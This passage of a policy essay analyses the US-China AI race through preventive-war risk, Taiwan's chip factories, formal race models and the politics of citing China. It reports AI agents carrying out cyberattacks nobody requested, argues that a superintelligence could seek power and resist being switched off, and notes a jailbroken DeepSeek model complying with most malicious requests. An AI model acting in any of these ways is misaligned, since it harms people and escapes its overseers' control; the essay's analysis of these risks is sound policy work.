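A preventive strike might also fail in practice. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre would destroy the chips, but a copy of the model might survive elsewhere. Lee's *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous* offers some historical evidence that such doubts matter. It compares twelve power shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945. War was likely when the declining state had a strategy of rapid manoeuvre, but the shift usually passed peacefully when that state expected a long war of attrition. Twelve cases are few, but the pattern suggests that leaders gamble when they think they can win quickly.

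Developers could reduce the temptation to attack by spreading their computing over many well-protected sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry resilient for this reason. Large training projects now depend on a few huge data centres, which are conspicuous targets. Iran has already attacked data centres in wartime, bombing Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But Iran was in an existing conflict with the United States and did not start a war over AI.

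The risk of war depends heavily on what leaders believe. Mazarr judges that neither government now thinks in terms of a sudden and final defeat, and that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual. But Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump in September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If Chinese leaders took that literally, they would have reason to think that the winner would gain a great deal and keep it. A preventive attack on the AI industry itself still looks unlikely in the next few years, mainly because it would be hard to carry out without starting a much larger war.

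### Taiwan

The United States and China already have a dispute over Taiwan that could lead to war. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of Nvidia's best chips on the island. Beijing claimed Taiwan long before its chip factories became important, and would still claim it if they closed.

The factories may help to deter a war. Companies worldwide, including Chinese ones, need chips from Taiwan, and fighting could stop production for years. An invader couldn't count on capturing a working industry, because the factories depend on their engineers and on foreign machines, materials and software. The chips also give the United States a stronger reason to defend Taiwan, which lowers China's chances of success. In the model's terms, the factories raise c and lower d₁.

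Taiwan's advanced chip factories could also give China a reason to attack. American export controls keep the best of these chips out of China, so China would lose less than the United States if production stopped. If Chinese leaders believed that a lack of compute was causing a dangerous American lead, they might decide to cut off the supply. They wouldn't have to capture the factories, because a blockade or a few missiles might be enough.

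Powell's work helps explain why the chips make a compromise harder. Some disputes are over things that affect future power, and he cites Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967 as examples. A state that gives way in such a dispute is weaker in the next one, and its opponent can't credibly promise not to demand more. If Beijing controlled Taiwan's factories, it could threaten to withhold chips in any later quarrel. Washington therefore has more to lose from a concession over Taiwan than it would if the island made no chips.

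However, attacking Taiwan would be a slow way to stop an AI project, because American data centres would keep the chips they already had. If a country's compute would otherwise double every year, a year without new chips would leave it with half of what it would have had. An attack would come too late to stop an intelligence explosion that was months away. If superintelligence were decades away, the United States would have time to build chip factories elsewhere. Chinese leaders would have the strongest incentive to attack if they expected compute to decide the contest within a few years.

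TSMC's new factories in Arizona could also either lower or raise the risk of war. The more chips the United States can make at home, the less China could gain by disrupting production in Taiwan, but the less economic reason Washington would have to defend the island. For now, Taiwan's chip industry probably does more to prevent a war than to cause one, because an invasion could mean fighting the United States immediately for a benefit that would take years to arrive.

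### Kreps's case for moving faster

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, draws nearly the opposite conclusion about speed in her chapter of the volume she wrote with colleagues. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, moving quickly, with enough openness for others to follow, would shorten that period.

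Kreps also expects AGI itself to help governments understand their rivals. They could use it to simulate a crisis and see how a blockade or sanctions might look to the other side. Rivals that used similar methods and got similar forecasts would be less likely to misread each other. Kreps assumes that governments could follow AI progress through test results, the amount of compute in use and what developers disclose about their models, and she doesn't propose publishing everything.

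A shorter wait could reduce the total risk of war. If each ambiguous year carries a 2% risk of war through misjudgement, the total risk is about 26% over 15 years (1 − 0.98¹⁵), but only about 6% over three. Shortening the wait from 15 years to three would then be worthwhile unless it added about 20 percentage points of risk in other ways.

But Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, shortening the wait would reduce the risk by less. Cutting the ambiguous period from four years to two would reduce the total risk from about 8% to 4%, and a small increase in the danger of preventive war could cancel that reduction.

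Her argument also addresses only one of Fearon's two causes of war. Better information helps when the sides disagree about their strength, but it doesn't solve the commitment problem, since both states in the worked example know all the numbers and still fight. Faster development can make that problem worse by turning a gradual decline into a sudden one. This wouldn't happen if both countries advanced at the same rate and could each see this, but neither can guarantee that.

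Better information sometimes makes war more likely. Powell gives the example of Britain, which made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what would satisfy him, but became willing to fight after Germany's occupation of the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939 made his aims clearer. Similarly, a Chinese government might become more alarmed if it learned exactly how far ahead an American laboratory was.

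In practice, speed and openness also tend to conflict. Kreps recognises that a state that reveals its progress may suffer if its rival stays silent, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. American companies keep secrets from competitors too, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who contributed to the same volume, adds that Washington and Moscow needed years of diplomacy and military contacts to make their nuclear rivalry somewhat stable. AI might change the balance of power within weeks or months. Kreps is right that governments need a clearer view of each other's progress, but they could publish test results and compute figures without speeding up AI development.

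## Why rivals may take risks that neither wants

Published test results and compute figures would show the United States and China how close their AI developers are to each other. That might calm both governments, or each might conclude that skipping a few safety checks would put it ahead. Economists and political scientists study this choice with race models, simplified games in which each side decides how much risk to accept in order to win. The models show what each government would have to believe for it to make sense to rush despite the danger, though they can't predict what either will do.

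### Skill and safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built the best-known early model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of n teams gets a random skill level c between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

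A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Let s be the leader's safety level, meaning its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, and let e be the hostility between the teams, where 1 is complete hostility. To overtake the leader, the laggard has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth about s − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level. With a lead of 0.3 and complete hostility, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If hostility falls to 0.5, it accepts a 40% chance.

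Averaging over all possible skill levels gives the overall chance of disaster. The figures below follow from the formulas in the paper.

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Range of skill (μ) | No team knows any skill level | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

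Hostility between teams makes the race more dangerous, and adding rivals usually does too. Large differences in skill make it safer, because a team then gains less by skimping on precautions. The race is safest when teams don't know even their own skill, but governments know roughly what their own developers can do, so the useful comparison for them is between the last two columns. Knowing the rival's skill makes the race more dangerous in the first two rows and safer in the last, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters less.

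### When information helps

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability:

1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

(Here and in the formulas below, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.) The number m is the decisiveness of the race. If one state's score is 0.2 higher than its rival's, it has a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88% chance when m is 10.

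When luck matters a great deal, cutting corners on safety gains little, so both states stay careful. Openness about their progress then helps, because a state that learns it is far behind stops taking risks. When small advantages decide the race, openness can be dangerous, because two states that learn they are close will both drop precautions. In a simulation with very hostile states, openness was safer than secrecy until m, which measures how strongly small advantages decide the race, reached about 6.

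Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had built 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented much of that build-up. Information had the opposite effect in October 1957, when the Soviet satellite Sputnik showed Americans that they were narrowly behind. They sped up their own programme and launched a satellite four months later. These cases don't test the model, and the missile case fits it poorly because the model allows for ignorance but not for deception.

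The atomic bomb project shows how a race can become more decisive over time. When early estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, physicists still published their results. Once the estimates narrowed, the United States spent heavily on the project and kept its work secret. It went ahead with the first test even though some of its physicists worried that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, which their calculations had found improbable.

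AI could follow the same course. A gap of four to nine months is small, so it would be most dangerous for the two governments to learn its exact size if both knew how to build superintelligence and thought it was near. The openness that Kreps recommends is therefore probably safest if it starts early, while it is still unclear how to build superintelligence.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a state takes less care when its rival's tests could also cause a disaster, because its own precautions then protect it less. If democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, a democracy will still take less care when competing with an autocracy than with another democracy. They base that assumption on how democracies fight wars, which may be a poor guide to how they develop AI.

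### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

People who think a race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In a trust game, by contrast, each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other, and races only if it expects a race. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are then both stable, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone.

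Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out which game applies in RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if:

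(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains, on average, by accelerating alone. If c is larger than that gain, the two countries are in a trust game. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, a country gains an average of 2 by accelerating alone.

| Cost of acceleration (c) | Both normal | Accelerating alone | Normal while the rival accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
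| 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

In the first row, each country accelerates whatever its rival does, and both get 5 instead of the 6 they would get if neither accelerated. In the second row, a country that trusts its rival not to accelerate has no reason to do so itself. But if its rival does accelerate, a country is never better off holding back, because the model subtracts the full loss from its payoff anyway.

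Repeated choices can make restraint stable even in the first row. Suppose AGI arrives in each round with some probability, and both countries develop normally unless one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Suppose also that AI brings in no income before AGI arrives. A country that accelerates first then gets 7 if AGI arrives in that round and 5 if it doesn't, compared with 6 for continued restraint. Restraint is therefore stable as long as the chance of AGI in each round is below 50%.

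A round here is the time a country needs to notice that its rival has accelerated and respond. If that takes a year, restraint breaks down once AGI is more likely than not within a year. Monthly checks would let restraint last much longer, though it could still break down because a country that accelerates may also earn more from its products before AGI arrives. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends another series of race games and finds that dangers that accumulate over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

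### When one state is ahead

The RAND model treats the two countries as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let one be ahead in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, and let a catastrophe cost more than victory is worth. Each state either races or pauses. A racing state has a safety level s of 0.85, so if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A pausing state has a safety level of 1. If both make the same choice, a state with a lead of Δ wins with probability:

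P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

σ measures uncertainty about the technology. A state that races alone gets a boost of B = (1 − s)/σ, equivalent to adding 0.15 to its lead. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, each state loses C.

Comparing the expected payoffs shows how large C must be before a state prefers to pause. Let Q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. Then pausing is better if:

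- the rival pauses and C > W(1 − e^(−B))Q/(1 − s) − 1
- the rival races and C > sW(e^B − 1)Q/(1 − s) − 1

Applying these to both states gives four thresholds. The table is for the case where the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1, so B is 1.5.

| | Either state at parity | Leader, with a lead of 0.2 | Laggard, 0.2 behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's chance of winning (Q) | 50% | 12% | 88% |
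| Pauses for a pausing rival if C exceeds | 1.59 | −0.38 (always) | 3.56 |
| Pauses against a racing rival if C exceeds | 8.86 | 1.35 | 16.4 |

When the two states are evenly matched, both race if a catastrophe would be less than 1.59 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If it would be between 1.59 and 8.86 times as bad, they are in a trust game, in which each will pause if it is confident enough that the other will too, and will otherwise race. Above 8.86 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

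With a lead of 0.2, both states race if C is below 1.35 and both pause if it is above 3.56. Between those values, only the leader pauses. If C is 2, for example, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. That is worth the danger for the laggard because it would otherwise very likely lose. The leader still has a 62% chance of a safe win and would do worse if it raced too.

At these settings, the trust game disappears once the lead exceeds about 0.13, when the leader would win 79% of the time. The leader can then pause without trusting the laggard, and the remaining problem is stopping the laggard from gambling. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives somewhat more reason for optimism on this point. In its model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, avoids a risky technology until it has caught up.

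A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, mutual pausing at parity is stable once C exceeds 0.81 instead of 1.59. Greater uncertainty has a similar effect. Doubling σ lowers the threshold to 0.76, because a state gives up less by being careful when haste is less likely to decide the result.

### Problems with the pausing model

Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% risk, based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. But those researchers were estimating the danger from advanced AI in general, not how much danger a race would add. Roussel and colleagues also use the same number for how much speed a state gains by racing, though there is no good reason why the two should be equal. If racing carried a 5% risk and brought a correspondingly smaller gain in speed, mutual pausing at parity would be stable only if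 C exceeded 2.93.

The states in the model also choose only once. Real governments could start carefully and change course after seeing what their rival was doing. This could make restraint easier or harder, depending on how quickly they noticed the rival's actions.

The word "pause" is more misleading, because the model describes slow, careful development rather than a halt. A state that pauses at parity while its rival races still wins 18% of the time, and if both pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence.

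The results would change if stopping were a real halt, so that a state that stopped could never win. Against a racing rival at parity, stopping would then be worth −0.15C and racing 0.425 − 0.15C. Racing would be better however terrible the catastrophe, because the rival would create the same risk anyway. Two states that trusted each other might still stop together, but neither would stop alone. The model therefore supports the moratorium in the paper's subtitle less than it first seems to.

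Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. They cite open letters, American opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes as signs that people increasingly fear losing control. The trend is probably real, but it doesn't show that the leaders of either country think a catastrophe would be more than 1.59 times as bad as victory would be good.

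### The argument that racing defeats itself

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) replied a month later in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept two assumptions that supporters of racing make: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know this and care most about survival. They argue that anyone who believes both should want to avoid a race.

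Rivals racing to build superintelligent AI risk a war that neither wants. If spies can steal the leader's work, the rival keeps up and the leader gains nothing by racing. If they can't, the rival faces permanent defeat and may attack before the project is finished. The leader would avoid both outcomes only if its rival was unaware of the danger, didn't know about the project or thought it could still win. Supporters of racing have to reject the first possibility, since they say the rival is racing too. Such a large project would be hard to hide, and a rival with a good chance of winning would leave the leader little time for safety.

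They also argue that if superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive advantage, loss of control is more likely. Such an advantage would probably require a very fast jump in ability, which would give developers little time to check whether their control methods still worked. An AI that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's army.

Rendall and colleagues explain that training rewards an AI for what it does, while the goals behind its behaviour remain largely unknown. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a superintelligence could harm people in pursuit of its goals without hating them. In the 2023 expert survey they cite, 40% of respondents thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. They also quote a review of the evidence that found no basis for extreme confidence either way.

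Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would be dangerous even if it obeyed its owners. The few people in command of it would have as large an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so an American victory could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

If racing is this dangerous, governments are in a trust game. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same, so even poor verification could be enough. But the payoffs are only illustrative, and the threshold is higher in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where a state at parity needs to be 79% sure that its rival will hold back if C is 2, and 20% sure if C is 5.

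Katzke and Futerman's argument works best against people who expect superintelligence to bring sudden and total victory. They accept that it doesn't apply to someone who expects AI to bring large but gradual gains, and say that the United States can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) addresses part of this gap by questioning whether the winner would get a decisive advantage. If it wouldn't, there is less reason to race. The danger of war may also be smaller than Katzke and Futerman suggest, because a preventive attack would be hard to carry out.

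### The case for racing

The best argument for racing is that caution takes time, and only a state that is ahead has time to spare. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this, since the leader's safety level is its lead divided by hostility, up to a maximum of 1. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, if the parameter C is 2 and two equal states don't trust each other, both race and the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If one state instead has a lead of 0.2, it pauses while the laggard races, and the chance falls to about 6%. A country that doubts it will ever get a trustworthy agreement could reasonably prefer that second outcome.

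The rival may also refuse to cooperate. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post, quotes and disagrees with a supporter of racing who says that the winner takes everything and "there is no pause button". In the models, a rival can refuse without being reckless. Suppose two states are level in the race. One thinks a catastrophe would be five times as bad as victory would be good, and the other thinks it would be only as bad as victory would be good. The less worried state races whatever its rival does. The more worried state would pause if its rival did too, but against a racing rival it would pause only if it thought a catastrophe more than 8.86 times as bad as victory would be good, so it races as well.

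In an even simpler example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, an outcome it considers just as bad. Holding back would double the chance of disaster, so the United States builds, and arguments about the horror of losing control don't change that decision. An agreement would change it only by cutting the chance that China builds superintelligence to below 10%. Supporters of racing add that a world led by a democracy would be better than one led by the Chinese Communist Party, which makes losing the race look even worse.

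However, the models give more support for having a lead than for racing to get one. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team's skill is set at random before the race begins, and no team can increase it. A country that gets ahead by skipping safety work has already accepted the danger that its lead was supposed to prevent. More computing power or better protection against theft could widen the lead without that danger. The leader would then have to use its extra time on safety, which is difficult for a government that doesn't know how close its rival is.

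A lead can also prevent mutual restraint. If C is 3, two equal states could both pause if they trusted each other, but a laggard that is 0.2 behind will race whatever the leader does. The leader might have to give the laggard a reason to hold back. *The IAEA Solution*, also from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a pact in which the laggard stays out of one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side gains by keeping it. With AI, however, a discovery shared for medicine or industry may also help the laggard build the system it promised not to build.

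## How the rivalry affects decisions in the United States and China

Race models assume that each side responds to what its rival does. American politicians and executives often say they are responding to China, but citing China is also a way to win support in Washington. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America calls it an open secret that people there can get anything done by attaching China to it. A leader who gives China as the reason for a decision is more believable if they didn't already want to make it, and if the decision had a drawback that only the rivalry could justify.

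The Biden administration's export controls on advanced chips, which began in October 2022, would have made no sense without a Chinese rival. Paul Triolo, a critic of the controls, estimates the damage to chip companies at hundreds of billions of dollars in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. It is harder to tell whether the rivalry affects decisions about safety rules, because many AI companies would want light regulation even if China had no AI industry.

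### The race story in Washington

American officials began to worry about a race in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman sought billions of dollars in public money for OpenAI, warning American intelligence officials that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project". According to Transformer, one official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar American programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

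Biden's senior officials also seem to have thought about AI mainly in terms of China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters who found them "unusually blunt in private" that every move was meant to keep China from getting ahead. These private remarks are better evidence than a speech because the officials played down the worries about ethics and jobs that they had voiced in public. In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden called for safeguards but insisted that America had to lead.

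President Trump kept the language of a race but changed its goal. Some of Biden's advisers feared that whoever reached AGI first would dominate permanently. Trump's adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by describing a race for "global dominance", but the dominance it describes would come mostly through sales and adoption.

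Technology executives have cited China when arguing against regulation in Congress, both as an example of too much regulation and of too little. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analysed Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and found that company representatives linked light regulation to American values, and that several senators then took up the idea. One chief executive warned the senators against copying China's rules. In 2018, by contrast, Mark Zuckerberg had told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors working under different rules.

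By 2025 the argument that the United States needed to beat China had support from both parties. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell making it at a hearing where Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

### What companies gain from the argument

*When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and three co-authors, examines the industry's role in the rivalry. One of the four also wrote Transformer's investigation, which is largely based on the paper. The investigation drew on advertisements, testimony, policy submissions, campaign spending and the careers of officials, and found that companies and investors used the race to argue for export controls, military contracts or lighter regulation, depending on what they wanted.

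Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America had to win "the AI War". OpenAI's submission to the White House that year mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. In August 2025 OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies they said would help China.

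Companies have cited competition with China when they stood to gain, but the examples here do not show that this changed what officials decided. In 2024, a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would let China take the lead. The governor vetoed the bill, but the main reason he gave was that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people would use them. The Pentagon more than doubled its request for AI funding between 2021 and 2024, but its generals had their own reasons to worry about China's armed forces.

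Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supported some of the research groups that, according to the investigation, shaped Biden's chip policy.

Companies cite China in support of opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports and Nvidia wants looser ones, and each says its policy would keep America ahead. Each position suits the company's business, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like to sell to them. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the Trump administration's enthusiasm for exporting American AI technology is connected to companies that could no longer profit enough from hardware controls. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the race a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them government patronage. Many executives at these companies probably believe what they say, and a self-serving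 argument can still be right. But because companies use competition with China to argue both for and against selling it chips, that competition can't settle the policy by itself.

### Safety decisions that leaders blamed on China

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. Sacks later said that R1 proved Trump right, because Biden's order had held back American companies without regard to whether China would restrain its own. Trump had promised to undo Biden's safety rules before R1 came out, so the model can't have caused his decision, though it made the decision easier to defend.

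There is stronger evidence that the rivalry affected Trump's decision in May 2026 to call off the signing of an order on AI and cybersecurity. Officials drafted the order after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos alarmed banks and other institutions. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) describes a voluntary framework under which companies would share new models with the government before release. *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump made the decision hours before the ceremony. He said that America was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

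There may have been a more ordinary reason for the postponement, as people quoted in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said several technology executives could not attend that afternoon. But a scheduling problem would not explain why the president criticised the text. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who has advised a Senate committee, saw the reversal as a sign of competing factions inside the administration. China was probably part of the reason, though perhaps mainly as an argument that one faction used against another.

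The order would probably have reduced the American lead only slightly. If every American model had to wait a month for review and no Chinese model did, the lead in released models would shrink by one month in total, because the delay would be the same for each new model. That would be a real but modest loss from a lead of four to nine months, and companies could keep training their next models during the review. Trump's objection makes more sense if he expected the voluntary review to become compulsory and much slower.

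Trump cited China again that September, the day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Trump said that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He also blamed "negative forces" for warning of "things that won't happen". A president who doesn't believe in the danger has little reason to slow down even without a rival, so his remarks are weak evidence of the effect of competition.

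Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted that AI needed "some guardrails" but said that losing the American edge over China would threaten national security. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) describes Congress as divided and inactive, and thinks significant safety legislation is unlikely before a major incident.

Competition with China has not ruled out every safety measure. Sixteen days after Trump's remarks, the White House announced the voluntary company commitments in its Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration also hasn't consistently put the US lead first. Rendall and colleagues point out that it repeatedly loosened chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Allowing these sales seems inconsistent with the government's unwillingness to risk its lead for a voluntary safety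 review.

### Pressure between American companies

Amodei's views have changed several times. Triolo recalls in The Cairo Review that in 2017 Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". In 2024 he wanted democracies to build AI quickly and limit their rivals' access to chips. In January 2026 Amodei still thought slowing down was basically impossible, because autocracies would continue if democracies stopped (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). By September he was proposing to slow the growth of AI capabilities, and Anthropic promised to take some modest steps without waiting for others.

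Amodei gave two reasons for the change. AI was speeding up the design of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. He feared that such a swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. China was at least as strong a competitor as it had been in January, and Moonshot had since released its impressive Kimi K3. But Amodei had become more worried about the technology itself, which suggests that a rival's progress matters less to people who think a disaster is close.

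The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the US government for regulation. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, publicly agreed with Amodei.

Their agreement mattered because American companies' closest competitors are one another. If the best Chinese developers are four to nine months behind, a company that delays a model by two months will still release it before they catch up, but its customers may move to another American company within weeks. China therefore becomes the main concern only when a delay approaches the length of the American lead. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that the race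 to AGI is between American companies, which use China to justify it.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety policy has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer, whether in the United States, China or elsewhere, releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

In May 2026, four months before Amodei's call, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued that the United States should aim for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It warned that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models with fewer checks and would make governments reluctant to regulate. That seems plausible, but the leading American companies are already in a close race with each other. A longer lead over China would give them time for safety work only if they agreed to use it that way or the government required them to.

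According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, strong open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have directly changed decisions about open release at American companies, including OpenAI. This pressure is mostly commercial, since developers who build on Chinese models are less likely to become customers of American companies.

### What China plans and pays for

The Chinese government's main AI programme, the AI+ Initiative, promotes the use of AI throughout the economy. Its targets include over 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and over 90% by 2030. Transformer notes that the programme doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are economic growth and coping with demographic change. China's economic planning agency has compared AI with the steam engine and electricity.

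The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 includes a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". But the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, so the phrase may be less ambitious than it sounds in English. Some of the country's best-known scientists also doubt that ever larger language models will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Zhu Songchun, who runs an AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

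Much of China's public money for AI goes to industry and self-reliance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI. As Anthropic points out, China's large programmes for making its own chips began years before the American export controls. The controls therefore did not create the wish for self-reliance, though they have surely strengthened it.

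Some Chinese companies' ambitions go beyond the government's plans. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only a stage on the way to superintelligence. His three-stage path ends with AI improving itself and surpassing people. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. The original promise comes to about $18 billion a year. The Carnegie Endowment expects the largest American technology companies to spend $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. Even allowing for the fact that the American figure covers several companies, Alibaba is pursuing the same goal with a far smaller budget.

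The shortage of chips also affects what Chinese companies try to do. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for them. They have strong industries and plenty of specialised data, so they concentrate on efficiency and adoption. This is probably the clearest effect of American policy on Chinese choices, but it also means Chinese companies might race harder if they had more chips.

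China regulates AI, though American executives sometimes suggest it doesn't. Drexel (2026) notes in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* that Chinese rules require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that ministries have worked on a general AI law since 2023, and that a Communist Party resolution in 2024 proposed a system to oversee AI security.

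But political control doesn't make a model safe in other ways. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had published tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When the US government's CAISI used a common method of getting around safeguards on a version of DeepSeek's R1, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. That difference is too large to dismiss, although Anthropic and CAISI both have an interest in the competition.

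### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

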